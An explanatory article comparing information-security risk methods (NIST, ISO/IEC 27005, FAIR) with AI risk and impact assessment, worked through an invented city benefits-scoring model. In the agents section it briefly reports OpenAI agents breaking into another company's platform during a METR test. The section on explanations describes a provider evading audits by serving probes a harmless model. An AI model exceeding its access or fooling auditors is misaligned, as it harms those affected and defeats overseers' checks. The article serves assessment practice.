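# Risk and impact assessment for AI systems beyond information security

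## How does an information-security risk analysis work?

A risk assessment identifies what could go wrong with an undertaking and estimates how likely and how bad each failure would be. For computer systems, the established form is information-security risk analysis, which estimates how likely a threat is to compromise information or systems and how much harm that would do. Artificial intelligence (AI) has led to two more kinds of assessment. An AI risk assessment identifies, analyses and evaluates the risks of an AI system, including risks to the organisation that runs it. An AI impact assessment examines and documents how the system may affect individuals, groups and society.

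An organisation buying its first AI system often already has a security team with its own method and forms, and may want to use them to assess the new system. Whether that is enough depends on what the security method counts as a loss, which is easiest to see by working through an example.

### The benefits example

This example and its figures are invented. A city buys a model to score the 10,000 benefit applications it receives each year. The company that developed the model is its *provider*, and the city is the *deployer* because it uses the model under its own authority.

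To build such a model, the provider collects old applications that caseworkers have checked and marked as correct or faulty. A training program then adjusts the weight the model gives to each detail, such as declared income or household size, until faulty applications tend to score high and correct ones low. A new application scores high if it resembles the old faulty ones, whether or not anything is wrong with it.

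The model flags 1,000 of the 10,000 applications for investigation, and the city stops payment on each of them while it investigates. Of the 10,000 applications, 500 contain errors, and the model flags 300 of those. The other 700 people under investigation filled in their forms correctly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application contains an error | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Application is correct | 700 | 8,800 | 9,500 |
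| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

### Assets, threats, vulnerabilities and controls

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security guidance for federal agencies, which other organisations can use voluntarily. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) defines an *asset* as any resource the organisation values, including intangible ones such as its reputation. The city's most obvious asset is its database of applicants, with their incomes, addresses and bank details. A *threat* is a circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system by unauthorised access, by destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or by denial of service. The standard example is a criminal copying the database. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that the source of a threat could exploit, such as a login that requires only a password.

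A *control* is a safeguard, such as a second login code sent to the employee's phone. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) is a catalogue of controls against hostile attacks, human errors, natural disasters, structural failures and privacy risks.

Security controls protect three properties of information, which set the scope of the analysis. *Confidentiality* means that only authorised people can see the information. *Integrity* means that nobody improperly modifies or destroys it. *Availability* means that people can access and use it reliably and in time. NIST defines information-security risk as risk that arises from the loss of any of these properties.

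### The NIST procedure

NIST sets out four steps: prepare the assessment, conduct it, communicate the results, and keep them up to date. To prepare, the organisation sets the purpose and scope, writes down its assumptions, and chooses its information sources and rating scales. Conducting the assessment takes six tasks, and assessors often have to go back and forth between them.

1. **Identify threat sources.** These are attackers, people who make mistakes, equipment and software that fail, and disasters or outages beyond the organisation's control. For attackers the assessor also rates capability, intent and how closely they target this organisation. The city lists criminals who sell identities, its own careless staff and a river that floods.
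2. **Identify threat events**, meaning what those sources could bring about. The assessor grades each for relevance, from "confirmed" (the organisation has seen it happen) down to "possible" (a somewhat credible source has described it). One of the city's events is that a criminal logs in with a stolen password and copies the database.
3. **Identify vulnerabilities and predisposing conditions.** A predisposing condition is a standing fact that makes harm more or less likely once an event begins. The password-only login is a vulnerability. An office on a flood plain is a predisposing condition.
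4. **Determine likelihood.** The assessor rates how likely the event is to begin, then how likely it is to do damage once it has begun, and combines the two ratings.
5. **Determine impact.** The assessor takes the greatest harm the event could do to the affected assets and rates it from very low (negligible) to very high (several severe or catastrophic effects).
6. **Determine risk** by combining likelihood with impact.

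Suppose the city's assessor thinks an attempt on the database is somewhat likely ("moderate" on the scale) and success is unlikely ("low"). In NIST's sample table, that pair gives an overall likelihood of low. Theft of the database would be serious but not catastrophic, so the impact is moderate. A second table combines low likelihood and moderate impact into low risk. If the city then adds the login code, success becomes highly unlikely, but both tables still give low, so the assessed risk does not change.

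NIST warns in its guide that risk assessments are "often not precise instruments of measurement". It acknowledges that a five-level scale makes it hard to rank risks within the same level, and that experts can reach quite different ratings unless each level is clearly defined. NIST also doesn't prescribe a rule for combining the two likelihoods. An organisation may use the table, or take the higher rating, the lower one or a weighted average. If the city had taken the higher rating, its overall likelihood and risk would both have been moderate, based on the same two judgements.

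In the tables, a risk normally cannot rate higher than its impact, so a low-impact event stays a low risk even if it is almost certain to happen. Where harm recurs, NIST suggests treating the occurrences as one event and rating their cumulative effect.

The guide replaced NIST's *Risk Management Guide for Information Technology Systems* (2002) in September 2012. In February 2026 NIST still listed it as final, with no draft of a successor. It is still used as a reference. SC Media's *NIST seeks public feedback on updated IoT security guidelines* (2026) includes it among the publications for organisations to consult when they add internet-connected products to their systems.

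### ISO/IEC 27005 and its two routes

The international counterpart is ISO/IEC 27005, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO (2022) presents it as guidance for organisations that run an information security management system under a companion standard, ISO/IEC 27001. The current edition is the fourth, from October 2022. A replacement is a long way off, because the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/IEC PWI 27005* (2026) shows only a proposal for a new project, received on 9 July 2026.

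Secureframe, a vendor of compliance software, summarises the process in five steps: establish the context, identify risks, analyse them, evaluate them and treat them. Evaluating means comparing each risk with the criteria the organisation set at the start, and treating means deciding what to do about it. The organisation decides only after treatment whether to accept the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place.

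The two documents differ little up to this point, but the 2022 edition is more distinctive in how it identifies risks. According to the certification body PECB, the previous edition had the assessor identify assets, threats, existing controls, vulnerabilities and consequences. The 2022 edition keeps this as the asset-based approach and adds an event-based one, which starts at a higher level with the sources of risk and the parties they might affect. In the annex to Standards Australia's *AS/NZS ISO/IEC 27005:2024* (2024), the Australian and New Zealand edition, the event-based approach covers the organisation's "ecosystem" and a set of "strategic scenarios", while the asset-based approach moves from lists of threats and vulnerabilities to "operational scenarios".

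In the asset-based approach, the assessor lists the city's database server, asks what could happen to it, finds the password-only login and describes the theft in detail. In the event-based approach, the assessor starts by asking who would want something from the city and how they might get it. A gang wants identities to sell, and its easiest way in may be the account that the model's provider uses for remote maintenance. An inventory of the city's own machines could well miss that account.

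The two routes complement each other, according to the compliance vendor Drata's account of the standard. NIST's reason for using more than one is that an assessment's starting point can bias it, so that some risks are missed, and a second pass from a different starting point helps catch them.

### Putting the risk in money

A rating of "low" does not tell the city how much to spend. For that, security analysts have a simple formula, which textbooks call annualised loss expectancy:

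*expected annual loss = loss per event × events per year*

The city expects a breach of the database once in ten years, at a cost of 400,000 euros. The expected annual loss is 400,000 × 0.1, or 40,000 euros. A control that cuts the frequency to once in fifty years reduces this to 400,000 × 0.02, or 8,000 euros, saving 32,000 euros a year. If the control costs less than that per year, the city should buy it, and the remaining 8,000 euros is the residual risk. If the control is the login code, it is worth 32,000 euros a year by this calculation, even though it did not change the result in the tables.

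The formula's weakness is that it gives only a single average. The breach has an expected annual loss of 40,000 euros, but it will cost the city nothing in most years and 400,000 euros in a bad one. A nuisance that costs 4,000 euros ten times a year has the same expected annual loss, though a city with small reserves would much prefer the nuisance.

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method devised by Jack Jones and maintained by the standards consortium The Open Group, refines both halves of the formula. It splits the frequency of losses into how often someone attempts an attack and how often an attempt succeeds. If criminals try to break into the city's database twice a year and one attempt in twenty succeeds, the city can expect the one breach in ten years. The login code lowers the success rate to one in a hundred. FAIR also splits the size of the loss into direct losses to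 the organisation and losses that follow from the reactions of others, such as fines and lawsuits. The analyst enters a range for each quantity instead of a single number, and a computer simulates many thousands of possible years. The resulting curve shows, for example, the city's chance of losing more than a million euros in a year.

Official guidance is also moving towards describing risk in financial terms. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announced a draft in October on how to express technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can weigh them against the enterprise's other risks.

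### What the method does well

This method works well for the problems it was built for. Stolen passwords, broken disks and flooded server rooms have all happened many times, so the assessor has catalogues of them to start from and records to estimate from. For accidents and breakdowns, NIST has organisations use historical evidence where they can, and its scale includes actual frequencies, with "low" covering anything that happens less than once a year but more than once in ten years. For attacks, the evidence includes past attempts, successful or not, and how many of them the organisation detected. This evidence goes out of date faster, because attackers change their target or technique when they encounter a control.

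The city can also test whether its controls work. NIST's Risk Management Framework, a seven-step process for federal systems, includes a step in which assessors check that controls are in place, operate as intended and produce the desired results. For example, someone can try to log in with a stolen password or restore last night's backup on a spare machine.

The calculation can be useful even when its inputs are rough. Suppose the login code costs 10,000 euros a year. Because it prevents four in five breaches, it pays for itself if the city would otherwise have a breach at least once every 32 years. Nobody at the city can know whether a breach would happen every ten years or every fifteen, but the code pays for itself in either case.

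### The 700 applicants

The finished analysis lists the breach at 40,000 euros a year before the control and 8,000 after it. The city might add lines for the flood and the broken disk. The analysis omits the 700 people whose payments stopped although their applications were correct, because nothing was breached. Their data stayed confidential, and caseworkers could open every file whenever they needed it. No one tampered with a record, since an authorised program produced the wrong scores in its ordinary operation. The applicants lost access to their money, but availability in the security sense concerns access to information.

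The method can account for people outside the organisation. NIST's examples of impact include injury, loss of life, psychological mistreatment and identity theft, and if the database leaked, the assessor would have to consider everyone in it. NIST's examples of harm to operations also include being unable to carry out a function with sufficient correctness. But the assessor considers an impact only if it results from a threat event, and NIST defines the level of impact as the harm to expect from unauthorised disclosure, modification or destruction of information, or from its loss or unavailability. *Affected people*, those whom a system's outputs or use can help or harm whether or not they use it, therefore come into the analysis when a compromise harms them.

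NIST's sample events include eighteen that involve no attacker, and nine of these are fires, floods, earthquakes and storms. In the one closest to the city's situation, weaknesses in programming languages and development tools introduce errors and vulnerabilities into software products. But the benefits model can be free of such faults, run exactly as its provider built it, and still be wrong about seven in every ten people it flags.

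NIST lets organisations tailor these lists, so an assessor could add an event called "model flags a correct application". At 700 a year, it would get the top frequency rating, "very high", which starts at 100 a year. But the assessor would have to think of the event unprompted, and would then need a loss per event for the annual formula. The city has used that formula to count its own losses, and a stopped payment saves the city money until it pays the arrears.

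## What changes when the system being assessed is an AI model?

NIST's security procedure gives little help with the 700 stopped payments for three reasons, each affecting a different task. People often cannot find a model's faults by inspecting it, so the search for vulnerabilities turns up little. A model makes some mistakes while it is working normally, so the assessor has no separate event to identify and rate for likelihood. The mistakes mostly hurt people outside the organisation, so the impact looks small when the organisation counts only its own losses.

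NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework for managing AI risk from January 2023, has an appendix on how AI risks differ from those of ordinary software. It lists fourteen risks that are new or greater with AI, and most of them concern models that are hard to inspect or outputs that are hard to predict. NIST also concedes there that earlier frameworks cannot adequately manage harmful bias or deal with models that an organisation buys in and then uses for a different purpose.

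NIST is revising the framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, which still offers the 2023 text for download. One reason, according to a note above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), is that the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The appendix has entries on similar topics, harmful bias and the environmental impact of computing, so the revised list may be shorter.

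### Opacity and the search for vulnerabilities

The assessor can find the password-only login by reading the settings, and can check that the second code has removed the weakness. In the benefits model, nothing marks any of the weights as a mistake. Suppose the model gives a higher score to applicants who have moved house twice in a year, because recent movers in the old files often mixed up their addresses. That weight helps to find faulty applications, but it also stops payments to people who have just fled a violent partner. An assessor who saw the weight might spot the problem, but in a large model the effect of moving house would be spread across thousands of weights, each of which would also contribute to other things.

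*Opacity* means that an assessor cannot tell how a model gets from input to output. Complexity is one cause. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the same framework, also mentions poor documentation and providers that do not disclose how they measured risk. So the city could buy a model simple enough to read and still be unable to assess it if the provider treats the weights as a trade secret.

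If nobody can read the model, testers can try inputs instead, but there are too many to try them all. A form with only 40 yes-or-no questions can be filled in 2⁴⁰ ways, or about 1.1 trillion, while the city gets 10,000 applications a year. With ordinary software, a tester can read the code to see which answers the program handles the same way, then test one example of each. A guidebook from the US Department of Defense (2025) treats comprehensive testing as no longer feasible for many AI components, for reasons that include opacity, unpredictable outputs and sensitivity to small changes in input. Because of that sensitivity, a correct score for one applicant is weak evidence about another who differs by a single answer.

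The city can therefore learn very little from an empty list of vulnerabilities. NIST cautions that an organisation's inability to measure an AI risk doesn't imply that the risk is either high or low. But the five-level scale has no level for "unknown", so an assessor with a deadline may well enter "low".

### Errors in normal operation

A security incident begins at a particular time, as the city's breach does on the night the criminal logs in. The annual-loss formula and NIST's likelihood rating both depend on such events.

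The benefits model makes mistakes during normal operation, without any triggering event. It flags 700 of the 9,500 correct applications, or 7.4 per cent. The city therefore needs to know how high the error rate is, whom the errors affect and whether the rate will stay the same, rather than how likely the errors are to begin. The general problem is *output uncertainty*, which means not knowing whether a given output will be right, or how often outputs will be wrong in use.

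Controls also work differently, because reducing one kind of error in an AI model can increase another. The login code prevents breaches, and its main drawback is the expense. To stop fewer payments wrongly, the city could investigate only the 500 highest-scoring applications. If 200 of those are faulty, wrongly stopped payments would fall from 700 to 300, but missed errors would rise from 200 to 300. Someone has to decide how many missed errors to accept to avoid one wrongly stopped payment. Security teams know this trade-off from spam filters and intrusion alarms, but a false alarm there usually takes an analyst ten minutes to deal with, whereas a wrongly stopped payment can leave a family unable to pay its rent.

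In practice, the city would not have the full table of results. It investigates only the flagged applications, so it learns that 300 were faulty and 700 were correct. The 200 errors among the other 9,000 go unnoticed unless the city also investigates a random sample. NIST includes this problem in its appendix, where it says that the "ground truth" (the correct answers to compare a model's outputs with) may be unavailable or may not exist.

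The rate can also change after the provider has measured it. NIST warns that training data may become outdated, and that measurements in a laboratory may differ from those in real use. Suppose a new rule changes how applicants must declare a partner's income, and the model starts to flag 10 per cent of correct applications. It now wrongly stops payments to 950 people instead of 700, without anyone having changed the model and without setting off an alarm.

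Assessors need a baseline to interpret even a well-measured error rate. If caseworkers wrongly stopped 900 payments a year before the model was introduced, then 700 is an improvement. NIST recommends a human baseline for systems that support or replace human decisions, but acknowledges that baselines are difficult to set up systematically because AI systems carry out different tasks from people and do tasks differently.

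### Losses that fall on other people

When the city accepts a residual risk of 8,000 euros a year from database breaches, it is mostly risking its own money, but with the benefits model it is risking other people's. NIST recognises that the residual risk of an AI system falls directly on its users and on affected people. However, it defines *risk tolerance* as the readiness of the organisation, or of another party involved with the system, to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives. Under this definition, the city decides how much risk it is ready to bear, although the applicants bear most of it and some of them may never find out that a model scored their forms. NIST says that laws and community norms can influence the tolerance, but it leaves the level to the organisation where no established guidelines exist.

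### Agents with valid access

An AI agent is a system that acts by itself, such as by sending letters or editing records. Security controls are meant to keep out anyone without permission, but an agent has permission. Suppose the city lets an agent close duplicate files, and it mistakes two brothers at the same address for one person and closes one brother's file. The login was valid, and the system's log shows an authorised change. NIST's threat sources include people who make mistakes, so an assessor could treat the agent as a careless employee, but the agent might close several hundred files before anyone checked the first. Agents can also exceed their permissions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 on OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's platform during a test.

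### Can security analysis be extended?

Not everyone accepts that AI needs a different kind of assessment. At a NIST workshop on AI and cybersecurity, NIST's Victoria Pillitteri described AI systems as in many ways "just smart software", according to OODA Loop's *NIST's AI guidance pushes cybersecurity boundaries*. On this view, organisations can adapt most of their existing controls.

Information security risk assessment can extend to many AI risks. NIST's 2012 guide already covers harm to individuals and lets organisations add their own threat events. Many AI risks are also security risks. An attacker can plant false records in the training data, or submit an application crafted to make the model err. Someone with access to the model can also query it repeatedly to copy it, or to work out whether a particular person's file was in the training data. In 2023 NIST thought that existing guidance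 did not fully cover such attacks. To fill the gap, it has since published a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its cybersecurity framework to AI, and has been working on versions of its control catalogue for AI systems.

The most developed attempt to extend the method is the mathematical framework in *A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components* (Camacho, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2024). It divides an organisation into blocks, some of which are AI components, and arranges them in levels. Each block has one probability that an attack will enter the organisation there and another that its defences will fail. Further probabilities cover the spread of an attack from one block to another. A computer then simulates many attacks and adds up the consequences. The paper illustrates the framework with a self-driving system.

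For the city, two blocks are enough to show the idea: the provider's remote-maintenance account and the scoring model. Suppose one attack in ten gets past the account's defences, and half of those go on to reach the model. The chance that an attack reaches the model is then 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. With two attacks a year, the city can expect someone to tamper with the model about once in ten years. The original analysis of the database would not have provided this estimate.

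Camacho and colleagues also offer a serious way to account for harm to outsiders. Their list of consequences includes deaths, physical and mental injuries, injuries to personal rights and environmental damage, none of which they express directly in money. They combine these with financial losses using a *multiattribute utility*, a formula that weights each kind of consequence and produces a single score.

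Camacho and colleagues list the consequences of failing to achieve each feature of trustworthy AI, as NIST defines it, but some entries leave out harm to the people affected. Discrimination is listed as an injury to people's rights, health and finances, as well as a cost to the organisation. For a failure to manage bias, however, they list only damage to the organisation's reputation and the cost of breaking AI rules. For a failure to make a model explainable, they list operating costs, lost income and damage to reputation. So if an applicant can't find out why her payment stopped, the analysis includes the city's losses but not the harm to her.

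The larger difficulty is that the simulation starts with an attack. If the city sets the number of attacks to zero, the simulated harm is also zero, but the model still wrongly stops 700 payments. An assessor could sensibly add a new starting point, "the model makes an error", and estimate its rate and the harm to applicants. But the assessor would then have to solve the problems of opacity and output uncertainty, and the security method has no tools for either. Extending security analysis works well for attacks on AI systems but much less well when a system does harm without being attacked.

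### What a common scale gains and what it hides

Organisations can also fit AI into existing practice by leaving each specialist's method unchanged and combining the results. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft from October, covers how to describe technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms. In its approach, each part of an organisation keeps a *risk register*, a list of its risks. These registers feed into one risk profile for the whole enterprise, so that senior leaders can weigh the risks together and assign resources. NIST similarly advised organisations in its AI framework to treat AI risks alongside other critical risks such as cybersecurity and privacy.

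This would help the city, because a manager who would never read a report on model errors may well act on a figure in euros. Suppose 700 people a year complain about their stopped payments, and each complaint takes up staff time worth 30 euros. The complaints then cost the city 21,000 euros a year. Once the city has bought the login code, the database breach has an expected cost of 8,000 euros a year, so the wrongly stopped payments, which were not on the list before, are now its largest item.

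But the 21,000 euros cover only the complaints. If each applicant is owed 800 euros a month and an investigation takes two months, the 700 people together go without 1.12 million euros while they wait. This doesn't count as a loss to the city, because the city owes them the money anyway. If the city makes its complaints line so hard to reach that half of the applicants give up, the registered cost falls to 10,500 euros, and the risk appears to have halved even though the applicants are worse off. The registered cost would also be the same whether the 700 lived all over the city or mostly in one immigrant neighbourhood, and whether they had savings or faced eviction.

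Describing the risk in terms of the city's mission helps somewhat. If the mission is to pay people what they are entitled to, the city could report that 8,800 of the 9,500 correct applications (92.6 per cent) went through without an investigation, but a manager may see that as a good result. And if the mission is to prevent wrong payments, the headline figure is the 300 faulty applications the model caught.

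A common scale helps the organisation decide what to spend money on, but it is a poor record of what happened to the applicants. The city therefore needs to keep a separate record that describes the people affected and what they went through.

### The data protection impact assessment

European law had moved towards a separate record of this kind before AI rules existed. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 35 requires a *data protection impact assessment* before an organisation processes personal data in a way likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The organisation must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people whose data it uses, and set out measures against those risks. Where appropriate, it must also ask those people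 or their representatives for their views.

This differs from security analysis because the risk is to the person, so a data breach can be serious even if it costs the organisation nothing. Processing can also be high-risk under the law when nothing goes wrong with the data. One of the law's examples is a systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them. The benefits model would very probably qualify.

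The criticism is of how organisations apply the requirement. The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero argued in *AI and Big Data* (2018) that assessments had traditionally concentrated on the quality and security of data, and that they needed to consider other fundamental rights and wider social and ethical values. In a traditional assessment, the city would check whether it may lawfully use applicants' addresses, how long it keeps them and which employees can see them. It could do all of this properly without considering whether the model discriminates, or whether an applicant with no income for two months can appeal quickly.

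This is a failure of practice more than of the law's wording, since "rights and freedoms" is broad enough to include discrimination and access to a remedy. But the law does limit the assessment to the processing of personal data. An assessor working through a list of data fields may not think of an applicant's children, who suffer when the payment stops even if the form never mentions them. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act later added an assessment in which certain deployers consider people's fundamental rights more generally.

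### Two assessments in the ISO/IEC standards

The international standards deal with the problem by requiring two assessments. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, much as ISO/IEC 27001 does for information security, and an organisation can seek certification against it. It requires an AI risk assessment and a separate AI system impact assessment. The organisation must take the results of the impact assessment into account in its risk assessment.

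The city's risk assessment might include the provider going bankrupt, the model's accuracy declining, and a court ordering the city to pay compensation. The impact assessment would describe what happens to applicants whose payments stop. With only the risk assessment, the city would consider harm to applicants mainly as a legal risk to itself.

Other standards explain how to carry out each assessment. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000, ISO's general guidance on risk, to AI risk management. ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), covers the impact assessment. Following it, the organisation documents the system's purpose, intended and unintended uses, data and algorithms, and the place and languages in which people will use it. The assessor then identifies the directly affected parties and considers both benefits and harms, including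 harms from system failures and foreseeable misuse. ISO/IEC recommends making these assessments throughout the system's life, from design to monitoring after release, and updating them as needed.

This arrangement is better than a single list because the harm to applicants gets written down before anyone converts it into a cost, but it does not settle how much that harm should count. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on how an organisation can establish thresholds for sensitive uses and scales for rating impacts, so the city would still set its own scale for rating the harm it does to others. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents and found detailed requirements for the structure of risk assessments but too little practical guidance on carrying them out.

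### Article 9 of the AI Act and its missing standard

The EU's AI Act makes risk management a legal duty for providers of *high-risk* AI systems, which include systems that evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits. Under Article 9, the provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that the system's intended use poses to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must then estimate and evaluate those risks, along with any that could arise from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must also take measures against the risks, test the system, and continue this process for as long as the system is in use. The remaining risk must be acceptable. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or the technical information it supplies. The city's decision to stop payments during an investigation, which causes much of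 the harm in the example, is largely outside the provider's control.

The law leaves the details to European standards. If a provider follows a *harmonised standard*, one the EU has formally recognised by publishing its reference, authorities presume that it complies with the matching part of the law. The standard for Article 9 will be EN 18228, which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are still drafting as prEN 18228. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft of May 2026, bases the process on risk management for product safety. The provider looks for hazards, estimates how probable and how severe the resulting harm would be, and reduces the risk until what remains is acceptable.

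The draft has almost the opposite focus to a security analysis. It covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and is expressly "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". Damage to property or data counts only if it can affect people in one of those ways. A provider with an ISO/IEC 23894 risk assessment would therefore have to do further work, at least if that assessment is mainly about risks to the business. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not set the acceptable levels itself, so two providers could both follow it faithfully and reach different conclusions about the same 700 stopped payments.

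CEN and CENELEC sent the draft risk standard out for comment on 7 May 2026, and their records gave 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date. DIN, the German standards institute, opened its bilingual edition, *AI Risk Management* (2026), for public comment from 11 September to 11 November. A formal vote normally follows the comment stage, but in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC made a temporary exception to speed up their AI standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft that does well enough in the comment stage can skip the vote, and the drafters then deal with the comments in the next version. If that happens with the risk standard, this autumn's criticism may not affect the first edition.

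The delay in the standards has already changed the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, the standards bodies missed both an original deadline and a later one. Only one harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management, had come out by then. The missing standards were among the reasons for the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 9:

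| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as deciding on public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already regulates | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismisses the changes as mostly cosmetic and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and more time doesn't change those demands. But the time matters a good deal to the provider of the benefits model. If the risk standard appears on schedule at the end of March 2027, the provider will have about eight months to apply it before Article 9 takes effect. If the standards bodies have another delay like those they have already had, the provider would have to work out for itself what an adequate assessment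 looks like.

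## How can a model be assessed when its workings cannot be read?

The city's assessor might be unable to read the benefits model for several reasons, which need different remedies. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016). A company or government may keep the workings secret to protect a product or to stop people from gaming the model. The reader may lack training, since most people cannot read code. Or the model may be too complex for even an expert with full access to understand.

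A contract, a law or an independent auditor bound to confidentiality can deal with secrecy. If the city's staff lack the training, the city can hire someone who has it. Neither remedy helps if the model is too complex to read. The city's remaining options are then to choose a simpler model or to gather evidence about the complex one without reading it.

The city should consider a simpler model before it buys anything. Suppose a points table with fifteen lines catches 290 of the 500 faulty applications in the same 1,000 investigations, while the complex model catches 300. With the points table, the city would miss ten more errors a year and wrongly stop ten more payments, but every applicant could add up their own score and dispute it. Many cities would probably accept that trade. The difference in accuracy may be much larger for other tasks, though, and a points table cannot do some tasks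 at all, such as holding a conversation.

### Testing from outside

One way to test a model from outside is the *paired-input test*, which compares the model's outputs for two inputs that differ in a single attribute. Researchers have long used the same idea to study hiring discrimination by sending employers matching job applications under different names.

Suppose the benefits form asks for country of birth. The provider sets up a copy of the model so the test doesn't stop anyone's payment. The assessor draws 2,000 past applications at random and makes two versions of each, which differ only in whether the applicant was born in the country or abroad.

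| | Flagged if born abroad | Not flagged if born abroad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged if born in the country | 180 | 10 | 190 |
| Not flagged if born in the country | 90 | 1,720 | 1,810 |
| Total | 270 | 1,730 | 2,000 |

Birthplace changes the outcome for 100 of the 2,000 forms. A foreign birthplace triggers an investigation in 90 of those pairs and prevents one in the other 10. The model flags 13.5 per cent of the "born abroad" versions and 9.5 per cent of the others, a difference of 4 percentage points. This model always gives the same form the same score, and the two versions of each form differ only in birthplace, so birthplace must have caused the difference in each of the 100 pairs. The assessor has shown this without seeing the model's weights, but needs statistics to judge how well the 2,000 forms represent future applicants.

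The provider might respond by deleting the birthplace question and retraining the model. A repeat of the paired test would then find no differences, because the model no longer receives the answer. But other answers can stand in for birthplace. Suppose the original model flagged 250 of the 1,250 applicants born abroad (20 per cent) and 750 of the other 8,750 (8.6 per cent). The gap is about 11 points, and the paired test attributes only 4 to the birthplace answer. The other 7 come from the rest of the form. Some of that may reflect a real difference in how often the forms contain errors, and some may come from details such as recent house moves, which are more common among new arrivals. The paired test cannot separate the two. The retrained model may also put more weight on house moves, in which case the gap would hardly shrink.

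Paired tests also depend on the tester thinking of the right thing to vary. A form with 40 yes-or-no questions allows 40 single changes, but 780 combinations of two changes and 9,880 of three. If the model penalises a house move only for single parents who have just changed jobs, a tester who changes one answer at a time may never find the penalty. Some changes also produce forms that nobody would submit, such as one with three more children and the same household size. Testers can learn little about how the model treats real applicants from its scores for these forms.

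In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022), Piorkowski, Hind and Richards of IBM made an early proposal for assessing a model almost entirely from outside. They considered a buyer who has a finished model but no development records and no access to its developers. They compared the assessor to a home inspector, who reports on a house without knowing much about how the builders worked. They proposed measuring five things: performance and uncertainty, fairness, privacy, resistance to attack, and explainability. At a minimum, the assessor would need to submit inputs, ideally ones like those the model will receive in use, and see the outputs.

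The comparison is a little generous to the AI assessor, since a home inspector knows where damp collects. Piorkowski and colleagues counted more than 70 measures of fairness alone, and warned that different measures of the same risk can conflict and that a summary score can hide critical information. The city already has two fairness figures, 4 points and 11, and a provider would presumably prefer to report the 4. IBM's own tools also needed extending within a few years. Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues acknowledge in *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) that the tools did not at first cover risks specific to models that generate text or images, such as confident false statements.

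### Explanations of single decisions

An applicant whose payment has stopped wants to know why, but she cannot find the reason in a table of 2,000 pairs. *Feature attribution* methods estimate how much each input contributed to the score. The simplest kind changes one answer on her form at a time and records how far the score moves.

This method can go wrong even with a very simple model. Suppose the model flags anyone who has moved house twice or whose income changed during the year, and this applicant did both. She is still flagged if the house moves alone are removed, because of her income, or if the income change alone is removed, because of the moves. Neither factor therefore appears to matter, although together they are the whole reason she was flagged.

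A more careful method uses *Shapley values*, which come from game theory. The form is filled in one answer at a time, in every possible order, and the method averages what each answer adds. Whichever comes first, the house moves or the income change, gets all the credit, so each ends up with half. This is a reasonable way to divide credit, but an applicant who reads "house moves: 50 per cent" may well wrongly think that correcting the record of her moves would restore her payment.

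Explanations that promise to tell an applicant what to change can also mislead. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, report that many explanation methods fail to identify which inputs actually cause the output. They also cite research in which adversaries manipulated these methods to make harmful decisions look harmless. The methods submit altered application forms to the system, and these often look odd. A dishonest provider could, for example, have the system detect odd forms and score them with a harmless model while scoring real applicants with a discriminatory one, so that the explanations describe only the harmless model.

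Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose, but according to Casper and colleagues these explanations tend not to match how the model reached its answer. An assessor can still use an explanation to decide what to test. For example, if an attribution method repeatedly identifies house moves as influential, the assessor can run the model on pairs of cases that differ only in house moves and check whether the output changes.

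### The provider's documents

Some facts about a model cannot be learned from its behaviour. Suppose the caseworkers who marked the old applications checked applicants born abroad more thoroughly and therefore found more of their mistakes. Errors by these applicants would then be overrepresented in the old files, and the model would learn this bias. Testing the model on more of these files would not reveal the problem, because they have the same bias. A document describing how caseworkers chose which files to check more thoroughly might reveal it.

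Providers often publish a *model card*, a short summary of a model's purpose, data and test results. Fuller documentation covers the training method, the source of the labels, the tests the provider ran and how it responded to failures. Casper and colleagues argue that an assessor can use these details to see where the developers took shortcuts and what further tests would be useful.

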